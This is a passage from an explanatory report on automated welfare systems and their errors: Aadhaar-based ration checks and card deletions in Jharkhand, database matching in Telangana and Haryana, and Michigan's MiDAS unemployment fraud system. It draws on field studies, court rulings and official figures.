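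The ledger was not accurate either. Households systematically reported receiving less grain than it showed. A fingerprint check confirms that somebody came to the shop, but not how much grain they took home. According to Drèze and colleagues, some dealers took fingerprints without handing over any grain, and some told customers that a check had failed when it had succeeded. Dealers had reason to falsify the ledger, and sometimes customers did too. The state used it to calculate deliveries, so if customers signed only for the grain they received, the shop's next delivery would be smaller.

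### Deleted ration cards

During the same period the state also deleted ration cards. In March 2017 its chief secretary announced that cards not linked to Aadhaar would become void on 5 April. Scroll.in's *Almost 90% of deleted ration cards belonged to real households, finds study* reports that the government first put the number of deleted cards at 1.1 million and later lowered it to 696,000. The government called most of the deleted cards fake.

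Muralidharan and colleagues checked this in a separate descriptive analysis, not an experiment. In the ten districts they studied, the state deleted 144,161 cards between October 2016 and May 2018, or 6% of all cards. That was three times the share deleted in the previous two years. The state deleted 36% of unlinked cards and 2% of linked ones. According to The Wire, 26 of the 213 deleted cards in the researchers' sample were fake. The other 88% belonged to real households. If that share held across the ten districts, about 127,000 real households had their cards deleted.

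Unlinked cards were more likely than linked ones to belong to ghosts, but ghosts were so rare that most of the deleted cards belonged to real people.

The analysis established that these households existed, but not that each was eligible. Drèze and colleagues accept that some may have been ineligible, but consider them a small minority because most rural households in Jharkhand qualify. They also note that the state did not tell people that it had cancelled their cards or why, and never published a list.

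Down To Earth's *Control and delete* quotes a local man, Lucas Korba, who says that families learn their card has been deleted only when they receive no ration. Officials then tell them to apply for a different card, which the state has issued since 2020 to people outside the national scheme. Korba says applying costs Rs. 250–300, more than many of the families have. A household that lost its card through an administrative error therefore has to pay to apply for another, and the deletion is not reversed.

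In September 2017 an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died after her family lost its ration card. The state's food minister confirmed that the card had been cancelled because it was not linked to Aadhaar. The government attributed her death to malaria, but activists and neighbours said the family had been without food.

### The dispute over what the study showed

Drèze and colleagues had already surveyed 890 households in Jharkhand in June 2017 and concluded that fingerprint checks brought "pain without gain". The experiment supported this conclusion. Both groups of researchers agree that reconciliation deprived many people of food, but they disagree about whether it reduced corruption.

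In a September 2020 article in Ideas for India, Drèze and colleagues objected that the finding of lower leakage did not come from the randomised experiment, because the state introduced reconciliation everywhere at once. Newspaper articles and a tweet about the study had given the impression that it did. They interpreted the fall as a one-off recovery of grain that dealers had accumulated or stolen earlier. By the fourth month, leakage was higher than expected from the earlier trend, and rations were still lower. In comments to The Wire, Drèze rejected the description of this as a success.

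Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar conceded in their reply that they should have distinguished the two kinds of evidence in their articles for the public. They stood by the finding itself. Deliveries of rice and wheat fell sharply in July 2017, but there was no such fall for sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile. The fall was also larger in areas that had been randomly given longer records. They added that their critics accepted the finding of increased exclusion, which came from the same method.

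This is good evidence that reconciliation caused the fall, but not that leakage would have stayed lower. Shops with longer records had more grain to account for, so a one-off recovery would also have been larger there. The reply cites a sign that dealers expected a lasting change. Before reconciliation began, those in the early areas expected the bribe for a shop licence to be 72% lower, though only a minority of dealers answered that question.

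The groups also disagree about which months to count. In the early areas, households bore 34% of the reduction in the first month but 49% over all four months. Muralidharan and colleagues think the first month is the better guide to the future, because the state followed its own formula more closely then. The state later granted many exemptions, and the ledger showed negative stocks at some shops. Drèze and colleagues regard those exemptions as evidence that the policy was failing, and note that the harm would have been worse without them.

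Researchers also disagree about what would have happened if Jharkhand had given every dealer a "clean slate" and held them responsible only for grain delivered from then on. In the 2021 version of their study, Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that this would have reduced leakage by 77% without reducing rations. They compared shops with different amounts of grain on the ledger and extrapolated to shops with none. Drèze and colleagues call the estimate very speculative.

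The reply answers that randomisation determined how long the records ran. This is a strong point, but the calculation also assumes that the extra nine months with the machine affected dealers only by adding to their recorded stock. The estimate would be wrong if, for example, dealers learned how to manipulate the ledger in that time. Jharkhand reintroduced reconciliation in August 2018, after the surveys had ended, so neither side had data on how it worked when it stayed in place.

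Drèze and colleagues question the need for a trade-off between leakage and exclusion, noting that earlier reforms in Jharkhand, such as wider coverage, computerised records and better public knowledge of entitlements, had reduced both. They also argue that reconciliation needs complete sales records, which simpler smartcards could provide. Muralidharan and colleagues agree that reconciliation does not need a live check against the Aadhaar database, but they see other uses for such a check, especially letting migrants collect rations at any shop in the country.

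### Why Andhra Pradesh had a better result

The gradual rollout in Andhra Pradesh, which the same three economists had evaluated earlier, reduced leakage and left recipients better off. The state used biometric smartcards, which worked offline, to pay pensions and wages from a public employment scheme.

Two years into the rollout in Andhra Pradesh, fewer than half of all payments used biometric authentication, and staff made the rest manually. Jharkhand, by contrast, was authenticating purchases for over 90% of households within six months. Of the recipients surveyed, 93% in Andhra Pradesh favoured the new system, compared with 44% in Jharkhand.

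Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to political priorities. Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service and let recipients keep the money it recovered, while Jharkhand wanted to save money. But the programmes also had different kinds of fraud. In Andhra Pradesh, much of the leakage was payments to ghosts and to people who had done no work, which an identity check can catch. Ghosts were rare in Jharkhand, so even a slow and generous rollout would have had less fraud to remove, though it could have spared many of the people who lost their rations because of an unlinked card. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that governments could require Aadhaar for benefits, but told them to provide overrides.

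### Deletions and re-verification up to 2026

Card deletions have continued across India. The government told parliament in 2018 that officials had deleted 27.5 million fake cards between 2013 and 2017, according to IndiaSpend's *In India's Second Poorest State, Govt Efforts To Curb Hunger Are Failing*. Outlook's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* (2025) reports another 24.9 million deletions from 2020 to late 2025, when 203 million cards remained. The minister responsible listed duplicates, ineligibility, deaths, migration and failed identity checks as the main reasons, and said the central government had received no complaints of wrongful deletion. The absence of complaints is weak evidence that the deletions were correct without an independent survey like the one in Jharkhand, especially if people do not know what happened to their cards.

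Many recent cases involve e-KYC ("electronic know your customer"), in which cardholders must confirm their identity against Aadhaar again. Sakina Begum, who sells plastic cutlery from her home in Mumbai, told Outlook that she went to her ration shop three times because the server kept failing. She completed the check in July 2025 but has received no grain since. The shopkeeper said her card had been cancelled and he did not know why.

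A shop owner near Pune said the system also uses Aadhaar to look up a household's income through its tax number, and blocks registration if the income exceeds Rs. 59,000 a year in towns or Rs. 44,000 in the countryside. It counts money from a state cash scheme for women as income, so one benefit can disqualify a family from another. Telangana and Haryana have gone further and use software to infer eligibility from many databases.

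Face authentication, which compares a live image from a phone camera with the photograph in the Aadhaar database, can help people whose fingerprints do not scan. However, it cannot correct a missing link or a wrong income figure, and it helps only if every office that relies on the check accepts it. In September 2026 Karnataka announced that it would not recognise e-KYC done at home on the central government's phone app, as Hruthin (2026) reports in the newspaper *Kannada Prabha*. The state had already extended its deadline to 20 October because of crowded shops and server failures. Hindustan Times' *Keralam seeks extension of deadline for ration card e-KYC* (2026) reports that neighbouring Keralam (Kerala) also asked for more time. Households in Karnataka that miss the deadline can also risk losing other benefits, including a cash payment to women.

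In the latest national drive, the central government planned to disable 15.8 million unused, or "inactive", ration cards starting in October 2026 and give their holders three months to reactivate them through e-KYC, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026). By June, Jharkhand had identified 802,685 cardholders who had drawn no rations for at least six months, according to the Hindi newspaper Deshbandhu (2026).

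Some of these cards will belong to people who have died, moved away or no longer want the grain. Others may belong to people who tried to collect it and failed. The ledger shows no sale in either case. In the 2017 survey, hardly any of the households that never collected said they did not need the food. The remedy is another identity check, which is hardest for people who could not pass the previous one.

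In an earlier round in East Singhbhum, a district of Jharkhand, officials flagged 164,237 inactive cardholders, struck off 50,323 and found 576 eligible, according to Deshabhimani's *Jharkhand Government Declares Over 50,000 Ration Cards Invalid in East Singhbhum* (2025). Only about 1% of the cases decided by August 2025 went in the cardholder's favour. Either the drive was much better targeted than the deletions of 2016–18, which would be reassuring, or many entitled people failed to prove their case. Researchers could find out which by visiting a sample of the households struck off, as Muralidharan and colleagues did.

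## Telangana and Haryana, India: matching people across databases

The fingerprint checks in Jharkhand tested whether the person at the ration shop belonged to the household on the card, but not whether that household was poor enough to qualify. To decide who receives grain or a pension, several Indian states now combine records of cars, houses, jobs, electricity use and deaths. In Telangana, a southern state, software linked poor families to other people's cars. In Haryana, next to Delhi, a central database listed living pensioners as dead.

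### How record matching works

When registers don't share an identifying number, record matching depends on names, addresses and birth dates, and spellings vary a great deal. In a technical explainer on Telangana's system, Amnesty International gives the example of "N Radha Murali Krishna" and "N Radha Muralee Krishna".

The software first cleans the records, for example by putting all dates in one format. It then sorts them into groups, such as people in one district whose surnames sound alike, and compares records only within a group. This step, known as blocking, is unavoidable because Telangana had over 380 million records, which would make about 72 quadrillion pairs. But if a misspelling puts two records of the same person in different groups, the software never compares them.

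Each remaining pair of records gets a score for how likely they are to describe the same person. A matching birth date raises the score, and a different father's name lowers it. A good method raises the score less for a match on a common name than on a rare one, because many strangers share common names. Pairs that score above a chosen threshold count as matches.

The last step, clustering, gathers all the matching records into one profile per person. This step can also spread a mistake. If the software wrongly links a labourer to a stranger's car, and has correctly linked that car to the stranger's house, the labourer's profile may include both the car and the house.

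The table shows four invented pairs, scored from 0 to 100.

| Ration card | Vehicle register | Same person? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| K. Venkata Rao, born 1958, Warangal | K. Venkat Rao, born 1958, Warangal | Yes | 95 |
| N. Lakshmi, born 1971, Hyderabad | N. Laxmi, born 1971, Hyderabad | No | 88 |
| Abdul Kareem, born 1965, Hyderabad | A. Karim, born 1965, Nizamabad | Yes (he moved) | 81 |
| P. Ramesh, born 1980, Karimnagar | P. Ramesh, born 1962, Karimnagar | No | 70 |

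With a threshold of 90, the software finds Rao's car but misses Kareem's, so Kareem keeps a ration card he is not entitled to. Lowering the threshold to 80 finds Kareem's car but also matches Lakshmi to a stranger's car, and she loses her rations. At 65, Ramesh is wrongly matched too and loses his. No threshold gets all four right, because Lakshmi's false match scores higher than Kareem's true one.

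The harm from a false or missed match depends on what the match is used for. If the matched record counts against the applicant, as car ownership does, a false match causes wrongful exclusion and a missed match causes wrongful inclusion. If the record supports her application, for example by proving her age, a missed match can exclude her.

Developers commonly choose the threshold by assigning a cost to each kind of error and minimising the total. Suppose a state enters Rs. 5,000 for every car owner who keeps a card, but only Rs. 200, the cost of handling a complaint, for every family it wrongly cuts off. This favours a low threshold, because the Rs. 200 leaves out what the family loses. Amnesty argues that governments also have an incentive to accept false matches, because an expensive system has to find enough fraud to justify its price.

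### One family and thirty databases

Telangana's system, Samagra Vedika, searches up to 30 databases, according to *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), a Pulitzer Center investigation with Al Jazeera. Searching so many databases makes a false match much more likely, even if any one stranger's record is very unlikely to resemble the applicant's.

Suppose a stranger's record has a one in ten billion chance of scoring above the threshold. In a register of ten million records, the applicant's chance of a false match is about 0.1%. Across 30 such registers, the chance is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or 3%. Telangana disqualifies a family if any member has a four-wheeled vehicle or a regular job, so the software has to check every member. A family of five needs 150 searches, and its chance of at least one false match is 14%.

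The real figure could be lower, because matches in some databases don't count against an applicant. The calculation also treats the searches as independent, although people with common names are likely to have most of the false matches.

### Bismillah Bee and the car owner

Samagra Vedika, developed by the private company Posidex Technologies, began in 2016 as a tool for the Hyderabad police to build profiles of people of interest. The state tried it on food rations the same year and was using it for most welfare schemes by 2018. Officials had previously decided welfare applications by visiting homes and inspecting documents.

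Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in a Hyderabad slum, peels garlic for a living. The state cancelled her ration card in 2016, left her renewal application unanswered for four years, and rejected it in 2021 because her husband supposedly owned a car. Her husband, Syed Ali, was a rickshaw puller who was then ill with cancer. Software had matched him to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali.

With help from a non-profit, ASEEM, Bee found the car's registration number and its real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong but then refused the application, saying the family's income was too high. The investigation found that this was untrue. Bee had still not received a card by January 2024.

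The software also linked a car to the family of Maher Bee, whose husband cannot drive because polio paralysed his left leg. In November 2023 the state's High Court found her eligible for a card, but she would have to wait until the government next issued them.

Officials had to give reasons and evidence to overrule the software, but not to accept its result. The investigation found that they often accepted the result even when applicants proved it wrong.

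Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in charge of information technology in Telangana, defends the system by saying that in-person verification depended on officials' discretion, was opaque and led to corruption. This is a serious argument, because an official who can grant a card after a visit can also ask for a bribe. But the new system is opaque too. The state refused to release its source code or data formats, saying the company had rights over them. SQ Masood, an activist at ASEEM, says local officials used to be able to explain decisions to people but now do not know the reasons themselves.

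### What the re-verification measured

From 2014 to 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. Some of the cancellations came before the Samagra Vedika software was introduced, so it cannot have caused all of them.

Masood challenged the cancellations in court. On 27 April 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to carry out field checks on all of the roughly 1.9 million cards it had cancelled under a 2016 central government directive. The News Minute reports that the state had considered 17 parameters, and that the judges thought it should have been more cautious. Masood's lawyer told the judges that cardholders had no chance to respond before they lost their cards.

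The state received 491,899 applications for re-verification. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed. That percentage excludes the cancellations that led to no application, about 1.4 million in all. Some of those cardholders had probably died, moved away or held a second card, but others may have been entitled families who never heard about the review or had given up.

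If none of the people who did not apply were entitled, and the remaining applications succeeded at the same rate, about 37,000 cancellations were wrong, or 2% of the total. If those who did not apply were entitled as often as those who did, the number is about 143,000.

The 7.5% does not measure the software's mistakes alone, either. Officials can admit a false match and still refuse a card for another reason, as they did in Bee's case. A family's income may also have changed in the years between the cancellation and the review.

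The government says that Samagra Vedika links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, and that it has corrected most of these errors. The Pulitzer Center investigation concludes from the re-verification that the error rate is much higher. But the government's percentage measures wrong links to vehicles and houses, while the re-verification percentage measures successful applications after a cancellation for any reason.

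Even if the government's figure of 5% is right, 93,000 of the 1.86 million cancellations resulted from such an error, and those families lost their cards because of somebody else's property. The government has also said that the technology "never misses the right match". A low matching threshold could achieve that, but it would also produce more false matches.

In January 2024 Ranjan told South First (*Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, 2024) that the software was up to 95% efficient at filtering out spurious applications, and that Al Jazeera had found only one genuine applicant whom the software excluded. The 95% figure does not measure how many genuine applications the software rejects, and the state itself had approved 15,471 people whose cards it had cancelled.

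Telangana nevertheless kept the software for a new round of ration cards, which drew two million applications. By July 2026 the state had 10.5 million cards covering 34 million people, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet* (2026). Cardholders had to confirm their identity through e-KYC.

### Why Amnesty could not complete its audit

An independent audit could have measured how often the software makes false matches, and Amnesty International spent 2023 trying to conduct one. It did not expect to get access to Samagra Vedika, so it planned to submit invented records to EntityMatch, the general-purpose Posidex product that Samagra Vedika uses, and analyse the results. The invented records could have the same format as the real ones because journalists and other researchers had already used freedom-of-information requests to learn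 how the state structured its data.

The audit ended because the researchers could not afford to buy EntityMatch. Amnesty adds that buyers of such software may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Posidex had not answered Amnesty's letter about the findings when the explainer came out.

Even a complete test of EntityMatch would have left doubts about Samagra Vedika, because the state might use a different threshold or compare different details. Home visits like those in Jharkhand, to a random sample of families with cancelled cards, could measure wrongful exclusion without access to the code, but they would be less useful for finding which step of the matching had gone wrong. Amnesty wants governments to give auditors free versions of such systems with access to the code.

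### Haryana's family identity database

Haryana relies much less on comparing names. Its database, the Parivar Pehchan Patra (PPP, "family identity card"), gives each family an eight-digit number and holds the family members' Aadhaar numbers. The state uses these numbers to find people in registers of births, deaths, land, government jobs, tax and electricity use. Since 2020 families have needed a PPP number to receive any state benefit, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024).

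The database made it easier to get a pension. Applicants used to need documents to prove their age and residence. Between July 2022 and March 2023, the state found eligible people in the database, asked for their consent and awarded 39,175 old-age pensions, according to the chief minister's answer to a legislator's question in the Haryana Assembly (*The Number of discontinued Old-Age Pensions*, 2023).

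The same answer describes how pensions stop. On the first day of each month, the database compares the verified income of every pensioner and spouse with the limit, which was then Rs. 200,000 a year. If a couple's income is over the limit, the pension department receives their details, marks the pension as inactive and ends the payments. The procedure includes a text message when a pension restarts but not when it stops.

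A 2021 state law allows agencies to treat verified information in the database as "conclusive proof" of eligibility. For new pensions, the department does not verify age, income or residence again. Staff who learn that an entry is wrong have to report it to the database authority through an online grievance process. Dutch agencies similarly depend on the tax administration for the official income figure.

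A shared identity number helps find the right person, but the facts about that person can still be wrong. To determine a family's income, the state uses tax returns, payroll data, payments to farmers for their crops and estimates from electricity consumption. Each member of a five-person local committee, which includes a government employee, a social worker and a student, also estimates the family's income. What the state calls "logic-based artificial intelligence" then produces the final figure. The government did not answer Al Jazeera's questions about how this works.

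Daya Kor, a 64-year-old widow, lost her pension in March 2022 because the database showed annual incomes of Rs. 600,000 each for her and her nine-year-old granddaughter. Her son says officials told him to get an income certificate to correct the entry, but he needed the family's PPP record to get the certificate. The state eventually restored the pension.

### Living people recorded as dead

Dhuli Chand was 102 when his pension stopped because government records listed him as dead. His family visited the district offices at least ten times, and he joined them five times. A complaint through the chief minister's website had no effect. In September 2022 he rode through the town of Rohtak in a mock wedding procession, with a band and a placard announcing that he was alive. The authorities then admitted the mistake and paid him. Punjab Kesari's *Haryana Dulichand Death* (2026) reports that he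 died in October 2026, aged 106.

Ram Chander and his wife Ompati found out in March 2022 that the database listed them as dead. They submitted a notarised statement that they were alive, and the database was corrected in July. Another government database still listed them as dead. Officials told Chander they had corrected the mistake, but the local data-entry operator told him they had not, and he kept going back and forth between them. The couple's pensions restarted after about six months.

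Records can also wrongly show a dead person as alive. Dhawan reports in *Errors in death-related records, several persons denied pension for months* that Nirmala, a widow in Rohtak district, lost her pension because the department listed her husband as alive.

Haryana had good reason to look for deaths among its pensioners. India's national auditor found that the state had paid Rs. 975 million to dead pensioners between 2017 and 2020, according to ThePrint. Over about three years, the state stopped the pensions of 277,115 elderly people it recorded as dead. Most of them probably were dead, since with around two million pensioners that is roughly 4.6% a year, a plausible death rate for people over 60. But if only 2% of the entries were wrong, over 5,500 living people lost their pensions.

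In March 2023, the state was still withholding 10,637 old-age pensions because of a reported death. Youth volunteers had reported 7,591 of these deaths, the family database listed 2,569, and only 477 came from the official death register. Many of the people the volunteers reported may have died without their families registering the death, so these figures don't show that the volunteers were often wrong.

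### How many pensions the state restored

The most complete count is in the Haryana Assembly's *Survey of Eligible Families*. In 2022 and up to 18 February 2023, the state stopped 104,655 old-age, widows', disability and other pensions based on the database. It restored 67,614 of them, or 65%, after rechecking. The government says it based the stoppages on information the pensioners had provided themselves.

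One district, Yamunanagar, accounts for 37,988 of the stopped pensions, and the state restored 90% of those. Nearly all of them came in a single financial year, which suggests a batch error, though the government gives no explanation. In the rest of Haryana, the state restored half.

These percentages show how often the state reversed its decision to stop a pension. They are not error rates for the whole database, because they leave out everyone whose pension continued. The remaining 37,041 include people who were ineligible or had died, and possibly some who were still waiting for a correction. If the second check was right about the people it restored, 65% is therefore the minimum share of stoppages that were wrongful. In August 2023 the chief minister gave figures for old-age pensions alone, saying that 44,050 (70%) of the 63,353 people whose payments had stopped were eligible.

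The rate was much lower for ration cards. In another answer under the same title, the government told the Haryana Assembly that 960,235 families lost their cards in December 2022, and that 130,068 had regained them by requesting a new check. That is 14%, but as in Telangana, the figure could not include families who did not request a check.

### Haryana in 2025 and 2026

People continued to lose pensions because of false death records. Mahavir Singh, 73, discovered in July 2025 that the database listed him as dead along with his wife, who had died the year before. According to The Tribune's *Pension predicament*, an official blamed an Aadhaar record that nobody had updated in the database. Elsewhere in Haryana, a bank marked nearly 200 living pensioners as dead. The Tribune reported that the elderly pensioners got their pensions back with arrears after several months, but 52 widows and disabled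 people were still waiting after a year.

In February 2026 opposition politicians accused Haryana's government of stopping 200,000 old-age pensions. In Yugmarg's *CM Sets Record Straight on Old-Age Pension, Slams Opposition for Deliberate Misinformation* (2026), chief minister Nayab Singh Saini replies that more than 103,000 of the recipients had died. A technical fault had kept the state from receiving death data from October 2024 until November 2025, and the state then stopped the dead recipients' pensions all at once.

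Continuing to pay while the data were missing protected living pensioners, but if the deaths were spread evenly over 13 months, the state paid out roughly Rs. 2 billion after pensioners had died. Stopping the pensions all at once risked cutting off living pensioners, because a mistake in the new data would take effect immediately. Paying the pensions for one more month while officials contacted each household would have cost about Rs. 330 million.

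In September 2026 Surjan Singh, an 80-year-old man living at home with his wife in Faridabad, learned that his pension record said he had died on 26 March 2025. That date, reported in Punjab Kesari's *फरीदाबाद : ‘साहब… अब तो जिंदा मान लो’* (2026), falls in the period of missing data, so his pension may have been one of those stopped together.

Saini also told the assembly that nearly 130,000 other pension cases had discrepancies in age, income or other criteria, but that the state was still paying those pensions while it checked. Rediff's *Haryana CM Saini Denies Opposition's Pension Cancellation Claims* (2026) reports that he defended the system with an example from 2011, when the state told 1.6 million people in 16 districts to open bank accounts for their pensions and only 1.14 million accounts appeared. Saini takes the difference as a sign of fake beneficiaries, though some of the people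 without accounts may have been real pensioners who did not manage to open one.

Punjab Kesari reports that in June the government gave pensioners 30 days to verify their birth dates in the database or lose their payments, and that in July it relaxed the rules to accept the documents of a pensioner's children as evidence of age. Before it introduced the database, Haryana had allowed this and had sent childless applicants without papers to a panel of two doctors. The database's 2023 list of accepted documents included neither option.

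The number of ration cards for poor families rose from 4.5 million in January 2024 to 5.25 million in March 2025, then fell to 3.99 million by January 2026, according to official figures in Lokmat Times' *BJP betrayed poor by cancelling over 12 lakh BPL cards after polls*. The opposition alleges that the government added families before an election and removed them afterwards. Saini says that incomes have risen and that some families corrected incomes they had understated.

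Rising incomes alone are unlikely to explain a 24% fall in ten months. Either the list had included many ineligible families, the state removed many eligible ones, or both. In Punjab Kesari's *‘Cruelty Towards Elderly’*, an opposition party criticises counting a farmer's total crop sales as income. That method would make some families look richer than they are, because it ignores the cost of seed, fertiliser and labour.

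The government has since returned to checks by people. In May 2026 Saini ordered officials to finish verifying incomes through village assemblies, according to Punjab Kesari's *Complete income verification through Gram Sabhas, says Haryana CM* (2026). In July the state announced that inspectors would go door to door to re-examine about 400,000 cancelled ration cards, as Punjab Kesari's *हरियाणा सरकार की बड़ी राहत* (2026) reports.

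## Michigan and Australia: income matching that created false debts

Wrong data stopped people's benefits in Telangana and Haryana, but in Michigan and Australia it led governments to demand repayment of benefits that people had already spent. Both governments compared the earnings claimants reported each week or fortnight with wage records that covered a quarter or a whole year. If the two did not match, software could assume that the person's earnings were spread evenly over the longer period, calculate an overpayment and begin collecting it.

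### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced its 30-year-old computer system with a new one, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million. It also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators, as Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, reports. Five claimants later sued the companies that had helped build MiDAS, and a ruling in their case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, describes how the system worked:

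1. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with what claimants had reported and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic contact had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14.
3. If no answer came, MiDAS concluded that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same conclusion, even if the claimant also said she had not meant to give false information.
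4. MiDAS, usually at night, issued notices that ended any current benefit and demanded the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment with interest, and then had the state and federal tax authorities hand over the person's tax refunds. If these did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the person's wages.

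The agency told Patti Jo Cahoo, the first of the five claimants, to repay $7,095 in benefits and charged her a penalty of $28,380, four times that amount.

Step 3 is the weakest. Silence is evidence of fraud only if dishonest people are more likely to ignore a questionnaire than honest ones. MiDAS searched up to six years of old claims, so it sent many questionnaires to people who had stopped claiming and had no reason to look at their online accounts. The agency did email Cahoo asking her to check her account, and she later admitted deleting some of its emails and leaving its letters unread because she was no longer seeking benefits. That was careless, but it was not evidence that she had lied in her original claim. The new questionnaire also omitted the old one's warning that not answering would lead to a fraud finding.

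Others never received the questions. Michelle Davison gave the agency her new address by telephone in December 2014. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and in January it issued a fraud finding. She says she learned of it only when the IRS took her refund. She appealed late and won in May 2017.

The companies called automatic adjudication a "myth" and argued that the agency's examiners had decided most of the five cases. The court said this made little difference, because the examiners had to apply the same programmed rules, which treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. The court also doubted how much the examiners had done. In one file, the software had moved the case from "pending" to "closed" within seconds, sometime between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

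CSG, a consulting company that advised the state, had recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed. But an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval. Telangana's officials similarly had to justify overruling a match but not accepting one.

### Wages spread over a quarter

Unemployment benefit in Michigan depends on what a person earned in a particular week, but the agency often had only an employer's total for the quarter. CSG had recommended dividing the total evenly across the weeks if the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures.

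The agency found that Khadija Cole had earned exactly $733.45 in each of the 13 weeks from 5 April to 28 June 2014, and that it had overpaid her $362 each week. It added a penalty of $18,824 to the $4,706 total. Cole's lawyers cited the identical figures as a sign that MiDAS had spread a quarterly total evenly across the weeks, though someone on a fixed salary might also earn the same amount each week. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so her case illustrates the method but does not prove that she was innocent.

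The agency's own review is stronger evidence that this method caused many of the errors. By May 2017 it had reversed 6,872 fraud findings in cases that staff had helped to decide. In 72% of those cases, the original decision had averaged wages over a quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not, so some of the reversals show only that the state could not prove its case.

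Faulty data may have been a second cause. Government Technology reports that judges' decisions and internal records point to problems transferring files from the old mainframe. The agency would neither confirm nor deny these problems.

### How often the fraud findings were wrong

Accounts of MiDAS usually say that 93% of its accusations were false. The figure comes from a 2016 review. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and the state overturned 20,965 of the 22,427 it re-examined. The unemployment agency carried out the review with the US Department of Labor, although a federal appeals court, in a passage that Gilman quotes, later credited it to Michigan's Auditor General.

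The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the final results in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*. They cover all the findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. The numbers of reversed cases in the last three rows are calculated from the agency's rounded percentages.

| Cases | Reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
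|---|---|---|---|
| First review, 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Final count: decided by computer | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Final count: referred to an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| Final count: all | 62,784 | about 44,100 | 70% |

The best single estimate is thus that 85% of the automated fraud findings were wrong. This figure does not cover errors in finding overpayments. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was much better at detecting that something was wrong with a payment than at deciding why. This mattered to claimants because a fraud penalty of four times the overpayment made their debt five times as large.

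Investigators' findings were wrong less often than the computer's, though their 44% error rate was still very high. The comparison does not show how much the investigators helped, because the cases they reviewed may have differed from the rest.

Only 4,955 other cases, about 7% of the total, had gone through an appeal. Without the review, most of the wrongful findings would have stood. The agency refunded $20.8 million.

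By then the fraud findings had already spread beyond the agency. Gilman writes that some people struggled to find work because fraud appeared on their background checks, and that others lost homes after their credit ratings fell. She says in one passage that more than 1,000 accused people went bankrupt, and in another that over 11,000 did. Cahoo learned the full amount of her debt from her credit report. When she filed for bankruptcy, the agency went to court to stop her from shedding the debt, citing her supposed fraud. A month later it issued a new decision in her case as part of the review.

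### Lawsuits in Michigan

Michigan switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and in early 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit over them. The agency promised to have trained staff review all potential fraud, send notices by post as well as email, obtain wage records that it could assign to particular weeks, and delay collection during appeals (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). The state legislature also banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies.

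Grant Bauserman's case shows why the promise about appeals mattered. In December 2014 the agency told him he owed $19,910. He protested on time through its website. In June 2015, before resolving the protest, the agency took his tax refund. In September it concluded he had been entitled to his benefits, cancelled its decisions and returned the money.

He and others sued for damages. The state argued that unemployment law already gave them a remedy. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven judges disagreed and held that people can sue the state for money when it violates their constitutional rights and no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create this right. The third would have applied an older test, which the state's Court of Appeals had often used, and refused damages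 in this case.

The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The agency accepts that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, but the settlement covers only those who had to pay, or lost a tax refund, without a chance to defend themselves (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023). The lawyers received 9,989 submissions from people who thought they might qualify, and just over 3,000 were due a payment (WXYZ, *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*). The average is less than $6,700 each, before legal costs.

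Cahoo and her fellow plaintiffs got much less. Two of the companies paid $120,000 and $60,000, and the courts dismissed the claims against state officials. In another case, from 2022, claimants alleged that the agency had made them repay benefits before their appeals were over, which it had promised in 2017 not to do. Gilman reports that a $55 million settlement in that case was awaiting final approval in April 2025.

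### What federal guidance says about silence and averaging

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights* (2015), issued two months after Michigan stopped its automatic decisions, required agency staff in all states to make every finding of fraud, because such findings require judging credibility and intent. It also directed states to contact claimants and verify a data match before acting on it.

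*Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights*, a later set of U.S. Department of Labor answers to states' questions, is more precise about claimants who do not reply. A state may stop paying a claimant until she responds if she has had a proper warning and a reasonable time to reply. But her silence does not show that any earlier payment was wrong, so the state needs other evidence before it can establish a debt. That evidence has to come from somebody such as the employer or the claimant, not from a second database.

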